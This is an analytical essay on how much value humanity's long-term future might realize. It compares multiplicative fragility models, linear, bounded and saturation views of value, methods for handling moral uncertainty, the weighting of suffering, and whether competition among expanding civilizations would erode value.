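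The number of factors is also arbitrary. The treatment of digital minds could be one factor or two, one for which minds people create and another for how those minds live. If each new factor is assumed to be uniform between 0 and 1, like the original, the split halves the model's mean without changing anything about the future. To keep the forecast the same, the product of the two new factors must have the same distribution as the original factor. If the two are independent and identically distributed, each must then average about 0.71 instead of 0.5. Someone who adds factors by drawing finer distinctions should therefore be more optimistic about each one.

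With a hundred independent factors, the mean score is 2^−100, or about 8 × 10^−31. One commenter on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* objected that if value is this fragile, people will get many factors wrong whatever anyone does, so even multiplying the value of the future by ten would leave it many orders of magnitude below the best. On this view, far more value would be at stake in worlds where something systematic, such as better reasoning or bargaining, gets most factors right. MacAskill replied that the objection works for a hundred factors but may not work for five.

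Such tiny numbers can't be fractions of attainable value unless some futures are worse than extinction. The best feasible future is defined so that there is a 1 in 10,000 chance of a future at least as good. That chance alone contributes at least 0.01% to the average, so F can't be below 0.01%.

In the model, the best feasible future shrinks along with the mean. With a hundred factors, it scores only about 8 × 10^−30, and F is about 10%, twice as high as with five. With two hundred factors, the average future would be worth hundreds of thousands of times as much as the best feasible one, so F would make no sense as a fraction. The scale stops working because nearly all the expected value then comes from futures above the 99.99th percentile. Another commenter had asked whether anything important happens in the best 0.01% of futures. Little does with five factors, when those futures contain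 about 0.2% of the expected value, but with a hundred they contain about 99.9%.

### Why great futures may feel closer than they are

MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that their intuitions strongly favour common-sense utopia over a 10% chance of the best future, but they think those intuitions are mistaken. Part of their explanation, as Brobin describes it, resembles the hedonic treadmill, people's tendency to get used to good fortune and want more. Someone living in a future that looks near-perfect to us would come to see how much better it could be. MacAskill's launch post compares this to Cockaigne, the land of plenty in medieval myth, where people stayed young and ate as much as they liked. Medieval peasants would probably think rich countries today are Cockaigne, but those countries are very far from perfect.

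This could explain why people would overrate common-sense utopia if its true value were low, but it is not evidence that its value is low. People on a hedonic treadmill may want more because they have stopped appreciating what they have, rather than because they have discovered something much better. The peasants could also have been largely right. Having enough to eat and seeing one's children survive may be worth more than most of what people have learned to want since. People living in a better society would discover improvements that nobody can imagine now, but those improvements could be worth a tenth as much as what they already had, or a thousand times as much.

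## How does the estimate depend on views about value?

How value adds up partly determines whether undiscovered improvements would be worth a tenth as much as what a happy society already has, or a thousand times as much. A civilization that stops at one happy galaxy has achieved only a small part of the attainable value if each further galaxy would add as much as the first, but nearly all of it if further galaxies would add almost nothing. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral view easygoing if many futures come close to the best feasible one on that view, and fussy if very few do. They think most plausible views are fussy, including several that look easygoing at first.

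### Value that grows with resources

On a linear view, the greatest achievable value grows in proportion to the resources people use. Total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, is the standard example, because twice the resources can support twice as many happy people. Suppose Earth's descendants can reach about 20 billion galaxies of similar size, and the best feasible future makes good use of nearly all of them. A civilization that turned the Milky Way into a paradise and went no further would realize about one part in 20 billion of the attainable value, and common-sense utopia in a single solar system would realize far less.

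Besides using all the galaxies, people have to find almost exactly the right use for them. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the beings that get the most joy from a given amount of resources to get far more than nearly any others people could create. The value of different uses is probably fat-tailed, meaning that a few uses are far better than the rest. For instance, one use in a hundred might be at least 100 times as good as the worst, one in 10,000 at least 10,000 times as good, and so on. A civilization that settles for a use just inside the best 1% would then get only a hundredth of the value it would get from one just inside the best 0.01%. If the values of different uses were spread evenly between zero and a maximum, it would get about 99% of that value. Nobody has built these minds, so which pattern holds is a guess.

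Value could also grow more slowly than resources without reaching a ceiling. MacAskill and Moorhouse give little attention to views of this kind because they find bounded views more plausible, but on some of them a future can fairly easily realize much of its attainable value. For example, at 500 billion solar systems per galaxy, 20 billion galaxies contain 10^22 solar systems. If value grows with the logarithm of the number of solar systems, a perfect Milky Way is worth a little over half of the best feasible future.

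### Ceilings on value

Many people feel that once there are enough good lives, more of the same matters less and less. A bounded view reflects this by putting a ceiling on value that no possible world can exceed. How easily a future could realize most of the attainable value on such a view depends on what the ceiling applies to.

The ceiling on value might apply to the universe as a whole. The universe is so big that whatever Earth's descendants do will probably change its total value only slightly. A curve that flattens towards a ceiling is almost straight over a short stretch, so within the range that humanity can affect, value would grow almost in proportion to resources.

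Average utilitarianism, on which a world is as good as the average wellbeing of everyone in it, shows how this happens. If N beings elsewhere have an average wellbeing of c, and Earth's descendants number n with an average of x, the overall average is

(N × c + n × x) / (N + n) = c + n × (x − c) / (N + n)

When N is far larger than n, the last term is close to n × (x − c) / N, so doubling n roughly doubles the effect. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (2020) proves that average utilitarianism converges in this way to a critical-level view with c as the threshold.

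Even a modest background population can reverse a ranking. With nobody else around, average utilitarianism ranks a billion people with a wellbeing of 200 above a hundred billion with a wellbeing of 100. But if slightly more than a billion other lives also exist, with an average wellbeing of 0, the larger population is better. Value is close to linear over the whole range, however, only if there is far more life elsewhere than Earth's descendants could ever add, and nobody knows whether there is.

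The ceiling could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. If it is extremely high, value is again close to linear over the range people can reach. If it is low enough to match ordinary intuitions, a modest civilization can get close to it. A simple function of this kind is

v(x) = 1 − e^(−x)

where x is the amount of well-used resources, in solar systems. One solar system gives 0.63 and five give 0.99, so all the others together add less than 0.01. Whether this view is easygoing depends on how it handles bads such as suffering.

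One option is to apply the function to goods and bads separately, which makes the value of a future v(g) − v(b). Both scores reach their ceiling early. If a civilization uses all 10^22 solar systems and devotes just one of them to bads, its goods score 1 and its bads 0.63, so its future is worth 0.37. MacAskill and Moorhouse likewise find that one part in 10^22 can be enough to prevent a mostly-great future, even when goods and bads have equal weight. A civilization spread over 20 billion galaxies could hardly avoid that much cruelty. This result assumes that the best feasible future contains practically no bads. Someone who gives such a future less than a 1 in 10,000 chance would have to set the top of the scale lower, which would raise the score of an imperfect future.

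The other option is to subtract the bads from the goods and then apply the function to the result, giving v(g − b). One bad solar system in 10^22 then makes no noticeable difference. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a view is plausibly easygoing if it combines goods and bads this way and sets a low ceiling on the difference humanity can make.

The table applies these functions to one future, in which a civilization makes perfect use of the Milky Way and leaves everything else alone. In the last column, the civilization devotes one in every billion solar systems, or 500 in all, to bads.

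| How value adds up | Perfect Milky Way | Milky Way with a few bads |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 × 10^−11 | 5 × 10^−11 |
| Logarithmic, goods and bads summed jointly | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Ceiling on the universe's value, with far more life elsewhere | About 5 × 10^−11 | About 5 × 10^−11 |
| High ceiling on humanity's difference (1 − e^(−x/10^22)), summed jointly | 8 × 10^−11 | 8 × 10^−11 |
| Low ceiling on humanity's difference, summed separately | 1 | 0 |
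| Low ceiling on humanity's difference, summed jointly | 1 | 1 |

### Can the easygoing view be defended?

MacAskill and Moorhouse think the view in the last row has serious problems. One is that tiny changes can greatly alter a future's value. A civilization might split its 10^22 solar systems almost evenly between bliss and misery, with ten more in bliss than in misery. Its future would count as near-best, since v(10) is more than 0.9999, even though almost half of its solar systems would be miserable. If it moved five solar systems from bliss to misery, its future would be no better than extinction.

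Another problem comes from valuing the difference humanity makes instead of the outcome. Suppose the universe will be worth either 0 or 10, with equal probability, and a project would make it worth 11 in the first case and 1 in the second. The project replaces an even chance of 0 or 10 with an even chance of 1 or 11, which looks like an improvement. But the difference it makes is +11 in the first case and −9 in the second. If gains count only up to a ceiling of 1 and losses count in full, the project scores (1 − 9)/2 = −4, so someone with this view would reject it. Rejecting it violates stochastic dominance, the principle that an option is better if it offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some.

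Very bad futures are a problem for any view that sets an upper limit on value. If the view sets no lower limit, the worst future could be about −10^22 when the best is 1. A 1 in 10^22 chance of the worst would then cancel out near-certainty of the best, and extinction would usually look preferable. If the view does set a lower limit, a civilization that had already caused astronomical suffering could cause much more with almost no further loss of value, so it would accept a very high chance of doing so in return for a small chance of a little happiness.

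One reader of their summary suggested a version that avoids the tipping problem, in which the world's value is people's average wellbeing multiplied by a function of population that levels off as population grows. The half-miserable civilization would score close to 0 because its average wellbeing is close to 0, and moving five solar systems would hardly change that. The Milky Way with a few bads would still score about 1. MacAskill replied that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed a view of this type, and agreed that it solves the tipping problem. But the view still has to be applied to the difference humanity makes, or it becomes linear in practice. It also violates separability, the principle that which option is better shouldn't depend on people the choice doesn't affect. On Ng's view, how well ancient Egyptians lived could affect whether it is good to create more people now. And because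 the reader's version lets bads grow without limit, MacAskill thinks it would probably make near-term extinction look very good.

The easygoing view's strange implications are real problems, but linear views have comparable ones. In an example from Forethought's *The Saturation View* (2026), total utilitarianism implies that a guarantee of a billion galaxies of bliss is worse than a gamble with a 99.99999% chance of a billion billion galaxies of extreme suffering, provided the remaining 0.00001% chance leads to something good enough. The best argument for the easygoing view is that it agrees with most people about common-sense utopia and goes wrong mainly in extreme cases, where intuitions are least reliable.

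### A ceiling that is hard to reach

*The Saturation View*, a draft from MacAskill's work with Christian Tarsney, describes a bounded, very fussy view. It starts from the thought that a universe filled with copies of one blissful life would be missing something, so near-copies of an experience add less and less value. The draft compares the possible kinds of experience to points on a colour wheel. Each good experience lights up its own point and the points nearby, and no point can exceed a certain brightness.

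In a simplified version with nine cells, each worth at most 1, endless copies of one life can add value to at most six cells, so a universe of copies gets no more than two-thirds of the maximum. A varied population can approach the full nine. The full view would need a grid of at least trillions of trillions of cells, and any one kind of life would reach only a tiny share of them. In *The Saturation View*, a later set of replies to readers, MacAskill concludes that near-best futures would be a very narrow target. Even a future full of joyful and diverse lives could achieve only a small fraction of the possible value if all those lives were human-inspired and none resembled AIs or aliens.

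MacAskill doesn't claim that this view is better than total utilitarianism, and many readers don't share the intuition behind it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that moving from copies of the best life to a varied population makes some people worse off and nobody better off. *The Reified Referent* makes a similar objection and adds that valuing variety could widen the range of experiences at the expense of stability and tranquillity, which should worry anyone who mainly wants to reduce suffering. MacAskill replied that most people wouldn't want to relive their single best moment for ever, and that the same may hold across lives.

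The draft treats very bad worlds as the view's main weakness. For example, someone might think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. They could take an action that adds one barely happy life if it is empty and a trillion lives of suffering if it isn't. If there is a limit to how much suffering can lower the universe's value, the trillion lives may barely lower it further, and the action can be better than doing nothing.

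### Averaging over moral views

Few people are certain which of these views is right. Suppose someone gives equal credence to three of them. Common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the first, 0.6 on the second, and almost 0 on the third, a linear view. The simple average is (1 + 0.6 + 0)/3, or 0.533, so common-sense utopia counts as a mostly-great future.

This average assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future matters equally on all three views. MacAskill considers that a big mistake, since the gap is the same size on every view only because extinction is defined as 0 and the best feasible future as 1.

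Variance normalization is another way of putting the views on a common scale. It divides each view's values by their standard deviation, so that every view's values vary by the same amount across the possible futures. Say there is a 20% chance of extinction, a 79% chance of common-sense utopia and a 1% chance of the best feasible future. On the easygoing view, values vary a lot, because extinction is fairly likely and far worse than anything else. On the linear view, they vary little, because 99% of the probability lies on futures worth practically nothing. Normalizing therefore gives the linear view about four times the weight of the easygoing one.

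| View | Value of common-sense utopia | Standard deviation | Weight (1 ÷ standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easygoing | 1 | 0.40 | 2.5 |
| In between | 0.6 | 0.25 | 4.1 |
| Linear | 0 | 0.10 | 10.1 |

The weighted average for common-sense utopia is (2.5 × 1 + 4.1 × 0.6 + 10.1 × 0)/16.7, or about 0.30. If the chance of the best feasible future were reduced to 1 in 10,000 and the chance of common-sense utopia raised by the same amount, the average would fall below 0.05, because the linear view gets more weight as the best futures become less likely.

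Comparing the views in pairs can have a much larger effect. It seems natural to say that a linear view and a bounded one agree about the value of one more happy life in a small population, and disagree only as the numbers grow. On a scale set by that shared value, a solar system's worth of happy lives can add at most 1 on any view. The best feasible future is worth 10^22 on the linear view, but close to 1 on a bounded view with a low ceiling. Averaged over the three views, common-sense utopia is then worth at most about three parts in 10^22 of the best feasible future. Even if the credence in the linear view were only one in a million, common-sense utopia would be worth less than one part in 10^15.

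The choice of method therefore matters more than the credences do. A person could give 10% credence to an easygoing view on which surviving futures average 0.9, and 90% to linear views on which they average close to 0. Simple averaging would give an F of about 9%, near the top of MacAskill's range, but the pairwise method would give an F close to 0. No one has to accept the shared unit, though. A defender of the bounded view could say that the two views agree about how bad extinction would be, which brings back the simple average. Letting a one-in-a-million credence settle the question is also odd. But the simple average isn't neutral either, and anyone who uses it to get a high F from some credence in easygoing views has to defend that choice.

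### How much should bads count?

Suffering-focused views can be linear too, and the pairwise method wouldn't drown them out, because the harm at stake on these views also grows with resources. Suppose a civilization spends a share g of its resources on goods and a share b on bads, and a resource produces as much of one as of the other. Its net value is

net value = g − w × b

where w is the weight of a unit of bads compared with a unit of goods. The future is better than extinction if w is below g/b, its break-even weight.

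| Share spent on goods | Share spent on bads | Break-even weight | Net value at w = 4 | Net value at w = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| 40% | 1% | 40 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 10% | 1% | 10 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 10% | 2% | 5 | 0.02 | −0.10 |
| 30% | 10% | 3 | −0.10 | −0.70 |

The last two columns use weights for bads of 4 and 10, the ends of MacAskill's tentative range. His range allows for moral uncertainty, so it is a compromise between views on which suffering matters far more than happiness and views on which they matter equally. The future in the third row is worth 0.06 at a weight of 4, which is within his range for F, and nothing at a weight of 10. The formula also works for averages over possible futures. A 1% chance of a future entirely devoted to bads adds as much to the average b as definitely spending 1% of resources on them.

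The weight given to bads relative to goods matters even more if there are ceilings on value. Suppose the Milky Way contains mostly goods and a few bads. On the linear view, the bads would need a weight of a billion to cancel out the goods. If goods and bads have separate, low ceilings, both reach them, and a weight of 1 is enough. At MacAskill's weights, that galaxy would then be worth between −3 and −9.

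A single weight also combines how much suffering a given amount of energy can produce, compared with happiness, and how much each matters. Anthis (2022), in *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, argues that value has no natural unit, so he treats one unit of good and one of bad as equal by definition. But he notes that when people imagine the most extreme experiences, the bad ones tend to seem larger, and that some people might judge a resource optimized for suffering to be 100 times as bad as one optimized for happiness is good. At that weight, even the future in the first row is worse than extinction.

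### Is the future worth more than nothing?

Philosophers have left open whether the good in all of history would outweigh the bad. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that Derek Parfit raised this question at the end of the last book he published in his lifetime. Parfit leaned towards yes, but his discussion was brief and inconclusive.

The most detailed positive case comes from Brauner and Grosse-Holz, in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (2018). They first considered a future in which humanity spreads into space much as it is now, with its farmed and wild animals. Their model gave a positive result when they weighted animals by neuron count and a negative one when they used the square root of that count. With the square root, an animal with a millionth as many neurons as a human counts for a thousandth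 as much instead of a millionth. Small wild animals, many of which die soon after birth, then outweigh happy people. Changing other low-confidence assumptions in the model could also reverse the result.

Their main argument is that future people will probably put more resources into creating happy minds than into creating miserable ones. Powerful technology will let people reshape the world to suit their preferences. Those preferences may match what we would want after careful reflection, or be unrelated to it, but they are unlikely to be its exact opposite. There are so many things to want that a mind whose values drifted at random would hardly ever end up valuing exactly what we abhor.

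The weak point is unintended harm. Future people may create vast numbers of digital minds as tools, and nobody knows whether such minds would be happy by default. Brauner and Grosse-Holz reply that even a little concern for welfare could matter a lot, because a mind built to be happy should produce much more welfare than a mind built to work produces as a side effect. They conclude that spreading into space has negative expected value only on views that give relatively strong priority to preventing bads. They think it has positive expected value on most other views that focus on wellbeing, but they don't call that majority overwhelming.

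They put little weight on the possibility that wiser descendants could end a bad future. People wise enough to do that would probably have created a good future anyway, and the worst futures are likely to be controlled by indifferent or malicious agents who would never end them. When they gave the future a 90% chance of being worth between −0.9 and 0.9, the option to end it added only 0.07.

Anthis, a co-founder of the Sentience Institute, thinks they left out many arguments, and he refers readers to a 2021 rebuttal by Anthony DiGiovanni. He lists arguments on both sides, scores them and combines the scores in several ways. About 30% of the resulting totals are highly negative, 40% are weakly negative and 30% are weakly positive, with hardly any highly positive. These figures show how his conclusion varies with the method, and aren't probabilities that the future will be good or bad. He advises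 taking all such estimates with "golf balls of salt", but he rejects many people's confident assumption that the future is very good.

Several of his arguments bear on the case from intentions. Factory farming and the suffering of wild animals are the largest sources of harm today, and arguably nobody intends either. The beings who can suffer may often be unable to protect themselves, and cooperation among powerful agents helps only those with something to offer. People could also cause harm on purpose, for entertainment, as punishment or to pressure a rival.

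Bads may also be easier to produce. If a good future has to get many things right but a single failure is enough to cause misery, an ordinary future will contain few goods and plenty of bads. A civilization that uses all its resources but scores one half on each of five multiplied factors has goods of about 0.03. If it also produces bads of 0.01, its future is worse than extinction when bads are weighted more than about 3 times as heavily as goods. This is awkward for supporters of the argument that great futures are a narrow target, because the argument lowers g and leaves b unchanged. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* goes further and treats the case against moral convergence as a reason to doubt that the expected value of the future is positive.

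Some suffering-focused writers think no finite weight on suffering is high enough. They hold a lexical view, on which preventing suffering, or at least the worst suffering, always comes before creating happiness. Anthis names Magnus Vinding among its recent proponents. Total utilitarianism implies that a world of wonderful lives is worse than one with any number of tormented lives, as long as the second world also contains enough lives that are barely worth living. Many people can't accept this, and part of the appeal of lexical views is that they avoid it. The drawback is that, on a strict lexical view, any large future that contains extreme suffering is worse than an empty universe, however happy everyone else is, and a single tormented life could be enough to make it worse.

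The central question then becomes how much suffering there would be. In *What might we infer about optimized futures?*, Vinding expects the futures with the most sentient beings to be ones in which technology has reached its physical limits. Many different goals would push a civilization towards those limits, but he thinks its values and institutions are less predetermined, so it may be better to try to influence those. He also doubts that bacteria or simple physical processes suffer, since some people with rare genetic conditions seem never to suffer even though countless basic physical and biological processes go on in their brains. If he is right, a large civilization need not contain much suffering.

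Even someone who expects the human future to be worse than an empty universe may have reason to want humanity to survive, because the universe might not stay empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that aliens, an AI that humans had lost control of, or another species from Earth could spread through space instead, and would probably share fewer of our values. If an empty universe is worth 0, a human future is worth −1, and others would replace us with probability p and create a future worth −k, then human survival is the better prospect when p × k is greater than 1. With a 30% chance of replacement, their future would have to be more than about 3.3 times as bad as ours. Nobody has good evidence about either number, and deliberately hastening extinction would be monstrous by almost everyone's standards and likely to leave survivors in a crueller world.

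## How much value would competition leave?

If competition decides what our descendants care about, they might share few of our values, just as aliens or runaway AIs might. Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* (2023), calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. The term excludes markets and elections that people set up on purpose, and compromises that leave everyone a little dissatisfied. By this definition, an evolutionary future could be good or bad.

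The rise of farming is a historical example. Early farmers were worse fed and sicker than hunter-gatherers, but a given area of land supported more of them, so they tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming. After thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer, though most people probably wouldn't have chosen this.

Competitive pressure looks weak today, when rich countries can afford many costly customs and restrictions. Assadi gives two reasons why this may not last. First, if the wealth people can get from a fixed stock of resources is limited, population growth could eventually bring incomes back down to subsistence, leaving people little to spare for anything beyond survival. Second, technology now changes so fast that few institutions have time to win out before conditions change again, but once it stops changing, selection could favour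 the same practices for millions of years.

### What competition could remove

Digital minds would be especially exposed to selection because their owners could copy and edit them. Suppose a firm employs ten thousand copies of one worker and finds that a version that never daydreams gets 1% more done. The firm will switch to that version or lose business to a rival that does. Assadi reports an extreme case described by Nick Bostrom, whose *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) is an early work on the subject. If consciousness doesn't help a mind compete, competition could eliminate that too, and the economy might keep growing with nobody there to enjoy it.

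Settlers of space could change in a similar way. In a scenario the economist Robin Hanson described in 1998, agents who use resources only to reproduce and claim more territory gradually outcompete those who also use them for other things, and the universe could end up full of settlers who want only to expand.

In a July 2025 talk, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to isolate the part of this problem that would remain even if people could make AI do exactly what they want. He assumes that human workers won't be able to compete with machines. Human values could still survive that, because machines can work for people's goals, just as a hired guard can protect someone else's children. He is also fairly hopeful about arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off, since all sides have a reason to agree to stop.

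He worries more about rivals whose values give them an advantage. His main example is "locusts", beings that only want to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. They might burn a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Someone who wanted to fill the universe with paperclips would hate that waste and might sign a treaty to prevent it, but locusts would gain nothing from a treaty because they have no other use for the galaxy.

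Less extreme rivals could have an advantage too. They may be willing to lie and steal, have no frail humans to protect, or spend less time reflecting on whether they are making a mistake.

Concern about suffering could also be a handicap. Suppose two groups both want to fill space with happy minds, but only one cares about avoiding suffering. That group has to check whether the machines it builds along the way can suffer, and it has more to lose if a war breaks out or someone corrupts its plans. The other group can expand without these concerns. After many rounds of expansion, the settlers at the frontier might care very little about suffering.

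If the same competitive pressure acts on every expanding civilization, whoever replaced us would create a future about as bad as ours. This also weakens the argument that humanity should survive because its replacements would do worse. If the human future would be worse than an empty universe, human survival would not be the better prospect.

All this depends on such rivals appearing. Carlsmith admits that it is a little unfair to search through every possible set of values for one that beats ours, because real competition may never produce it. There is also no single ranking of competitive strength, since the winner can depend on the environment, as with a shark that beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land.

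### Could a competitive world be good anyway?

Hanson takes a more favourable view of competitive futures than most writers. His 2016 book *The Age of Em* describes a society of software copies of human brains, which compete for work at wages close to subsistence. He thinks their lives could still be worth living. Assadi notes that other writers disagree about this and leaves the question for future work. Competition might make digital workers enjoy their jobs more, but it might also make them more afraid of doing badly. Both could raise output, so we couldn't tell from a forecast of high productivity whether the workers would be happy.

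Carlsmith also thinks people may be too gloomy about the locusts. To cross space and fight off rivals, they would probably have to be extremely intelligent and keep learning. If any sufficiently intelligent mind that models itself is conscious, there would be a great deal of consciousness in their world. Their world might also be varied, with strategies and ways of life changing all the time, as in an ecosystem. He compares it to nature today, about which people have very mixed feelings. Still, he wouldn't simply let unlimited competition happen, because he finds it plausible enough that the result would be really bad.

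Competition would at least give its participants something difficult and important to do, which a society that had solved all its problems might lack. This is some comfort, but only if the participants are still conscious and can find things meaningful.

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that some valuable things are useful for almost any goal. Whatever people want, they will probably acquire knowledge and build complex systems, so if those things are good in themselves, even a future where nobody cares about the good will contain some of it. But people who want something only as a means usually produce less of it than people who value it for itself. Someone who loves owning books will end up with more of them than someone who just wants to be well read. They conclude that such a future could be very good in absolute terms, but is unlikely to be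 mostly-great if only a narrow range of futures would qualify.

### Expanding first and living well later

The most direct reply to the pessimists is that people with good values can compete as hard as everyone else and later use the resources they gain to pursue those values. Assadi traces this argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012. For example, a civilization that wants happy worlds could send out self-copying probes as fast as possible, claim the most distant galaxies it can reach, and only then start to build anything worthwhile.

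The probes would have to carry instructions for what to do once the race was over. But they would need huge amounts of data for navigation and manufacturing anyway, so the extra instructions would add almost no weight. If the instructions slowed a probe by one part in a trillion, it would fall a hundredth of a light year behind over 10 billion light years, which launching four days earlier would make up. Probes could also compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so their goals would change far less than the traits of living things do.

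A simple geometric model shows how much depends on the size of the penalty. Two civilizations start a distance d apart and expand at the same time, and the slower one travels at a fraction k of the other's speed. If we ignore the expansion of space and let fast probes fly straight past the slower side's territory, the slower civilization gets a sphere with radius

r = d × k / (1 − k²)

With a starting distance of 10 light years and a penalty of one part in a trillion, the radius is about 5 trillion light years. That is much further than anyone can travel, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. The two civilizations therefore divide the reachable galaxies almost evenly. If neither wastes anything, the result could be half as good as if the better civilization had everything. But with a 1% penalty, the radius is only about 500 light years, a small part of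 the Milky Way.

Shulman's argument holds if locusts gain almost nothing by burning galaxies, but a gain of 1% would be a serious problem for it. The better civilization could keep up by burning galaxies too, and would have reason to as long as this let it reach and save more than it destroyed. It would then keep its share of a smaller total. Near the edge of the reachable universe, few new galaxies would be left to win, so neither side would have reason to burn the last ones. If both sides burned everything except the outermost tenth of the reachable distance, about 27% of the volume would survive, because most of a sphere's volume is far from its centre.

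A civilization also has to launch in time. One comment on Carlsmith's talk warns that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect first. At close to the speed of light, a year of deliberation would put a probe a hundred times as far behind as the instructions in the example. People could reduce this delay by launching at once and sending further orders later, if the probes reliably obeyed them.

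Civilizations then have to keep what they have claimed. Distance protected the hunter-gatherers of the Andaman Islands from farmers until sailors could reach them. It might also protect galaxies, and in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from each other altogether. But if attackers have the advantage, a civilization may have to spend most of its resources on weapons instead of happy lives. Carlsmith is not confident that defence will win in space, though people often tell him they are. Assadi also considers it unclear.

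### Does selection favour altruists?

Christiano developed the case for optimism in 2013. His central claim was that "What natural selection selects for is patience." Patient investors save more and end up richer. People who care about the distant future may have more children or work harder to shape institutions that last. Eventually, the most influential people should be those whose predecessors cared about the long run. Christiano expected many of them to be altruists, because most selfish wishes concern the near future. Crawford (2024) quotes and disputes this claim about patience in *Should we expect the future to be good?*

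On this account, natural selection seems to favour selfishness only because animals are bad at planning. They can't work out that they need territory now to do good in a thousand years, so they had to evolve a direct desire for food, territory and offspring. An agent that can plan that far ahead will pursue territory whatever it ultimately wants. AI might also be able to pass its goals on intact, whereas humans can't copy their values exactly into their children.

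Crawford models this kind of selection with the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory,

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

where xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the average rate. A group's share grows whenever it spreads faster than average. If patient altruists start with 1% of the population and everyone else is short-sighted, the altruists' share approaches 100% as long as they always spread faster.

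With rates of 1.1 and 1, the altruists need about 17 periods to grow from 1% to 5%, and about 46 to reach half. (Crawford gives seven periods for the rise to 5%, which doesn't match the equation.) A period could be a year or a decade, depending on how fast values spread.

MacAskill and Moorhouse object, in Forethought's essay, that selection may not have enough time to work. If people make the major decisions soon and those decisions persist, selection will have changed little by then. In the example, the altruists would still be under 2% of the population after five periods. Locking in values early could help or hurt, depending on who does it, but it would happen before patience had brought much advantage.

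MacAskill and Moorhouse also object that patience can serve any goal. Someone who wants to live in luxury for a billion years, own as many galaxies as possible or establish one religion everywhere has a reason to save. Selection for patience removes short-sighted people, but it doesn't favour good aims over bad ones among those who remain. They add that it may be right to care less about the distant future, in which case selection would favour people who care about it too much.

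Crawford shows that altruists could be crowded out if some of the patient people are fanatics. In one example, altruists start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, fanatics start at 0.2% and spread at 1.8, and everyone else spreads at 1. The altruists reach about 20% after eight periods, but by the twentieth they are back to about 1% and nearly everyone else is a fanatic.

Crawford doesn't think that any group would keep such an advantage forever, and the rates are invented. But they illustrate why altruists would have to keep up with other patient people, including those more willing to seize power or silence opponents, as well as beat short-sighted people. Altruists may cooperate better and see the world more accurately, but they may also be slower to take drastic action because they worry about getting it wrong.

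### A simple model of what is left

These disagreements are easier to compare in a simple formula:

fraction kept = (1 − c) × a × u

Here c is the share of resources that competition consumes, a is the share of the remainder held by agents who value good things, and u is how well they use it compared with the best use. The formula assumes that value is proportional to resources. On an easygoing view that puts a low ceiling on value, even a tiny surviving share could be enough, as long as the rest of the universe didn't contain too much suffering.

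The inputs below are illustrative and don't come from any of the writers.

| Illustrative case | Resources left (1 − c) | Share held (a) | How well used (u) | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even split, with no waste and perfect use | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Patient altruists win but have only a rough idea of what is good | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Patience serves many different goals | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.045 |
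| Both sides burn all but the outermost tenth | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| Fanatics outgrow altruists | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.0045 |

Several very different cases give results near MacAskill's 5% to 10%, so people could agree on the overall figure while expecting quite different futures. The match is not evidence for his figure, because slightly different inputs would give different results.

The formula counts only what agents who value good things create, and gives everyone else's activity a value of zero. Hanson's view suggests that this is too low. If v is the average value that everyone else gets from their resources, on the same scale as u, the formula becomes

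fraction kept = (1 − c) × (a × u + (1 − a) × v)

Christiano thought that altruists would create most of the value even if they held only 1% of the resources, which requires u to be more than 99 times v. If altruists used their 1% perfectly (u = 1) and v were 0.05, over 80% of the total value would come from people who weren't trying to create it. v could also be negative, and an average of about −0.01 across the other 99% of resources would cancel out all the value the altruists created.

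| Input | Reasons to expect a high value | Reasons to expect a low value |
|---|---|---|
| Resources left | Shulman: nobody has a reason to burn the last galaxies | Carlsmith: locusts enjoy the waste, and their rivals may have to arm |
| Share held by agents who value good things | Shulman: keeping one's values costs almost no speed; Christiano: selection rewards patience | Forethought: patience serves any goal; Crawford: fanatics may spread faster |
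| How well they use it | Christiano: other people's long-term values are only modestly worse than his own | Crawford: altruists could fail to align AI, or give it values they would later reject |
| Value from everyone else | Hanson: lives under hard competition can be worth living | Bostrom: competition may eliminate consciousness |

### Published numbers

There are hardly any estimates of how much value would survive competition. Carlsmith gives no figure, and Crawford argues that nobody has a principled way to choose one. The closest thing to an estimate comes from a reader commenting on Carlsmith's talk, who put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at perhaps 80% and concluded that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the value in expectation. This seems to assume that nearly all the value is lost if attackers have the advantage and almost none if defenders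 do.

The 20% loss is a proportion of what the future would otherwise be worth, so someone who expected 10% of attainable value without locusts would lower that to 8%. The 20% leaves out other dangers, such as someone with few resources setting off vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the physics of empty space that would destroy everything it reached.

Christiano guessed that, by his own standards, a mixture of humanity's long-term values would be perhaps ten times worse than his own values, and probably not a thousand times worse. That corresponds to a × u of about 0.1 in the model. But his guess assumes that people with different values bargain successfully, so it isn't an estimate of what competition alone would leave.

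Assadi asks how likely competition is to decide the future in the first place. Any of three conditions might prevent it: a world government, strong coordination among many powers, or a lasting advantage for defenders. If competition is bound to prevail without all three, then

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

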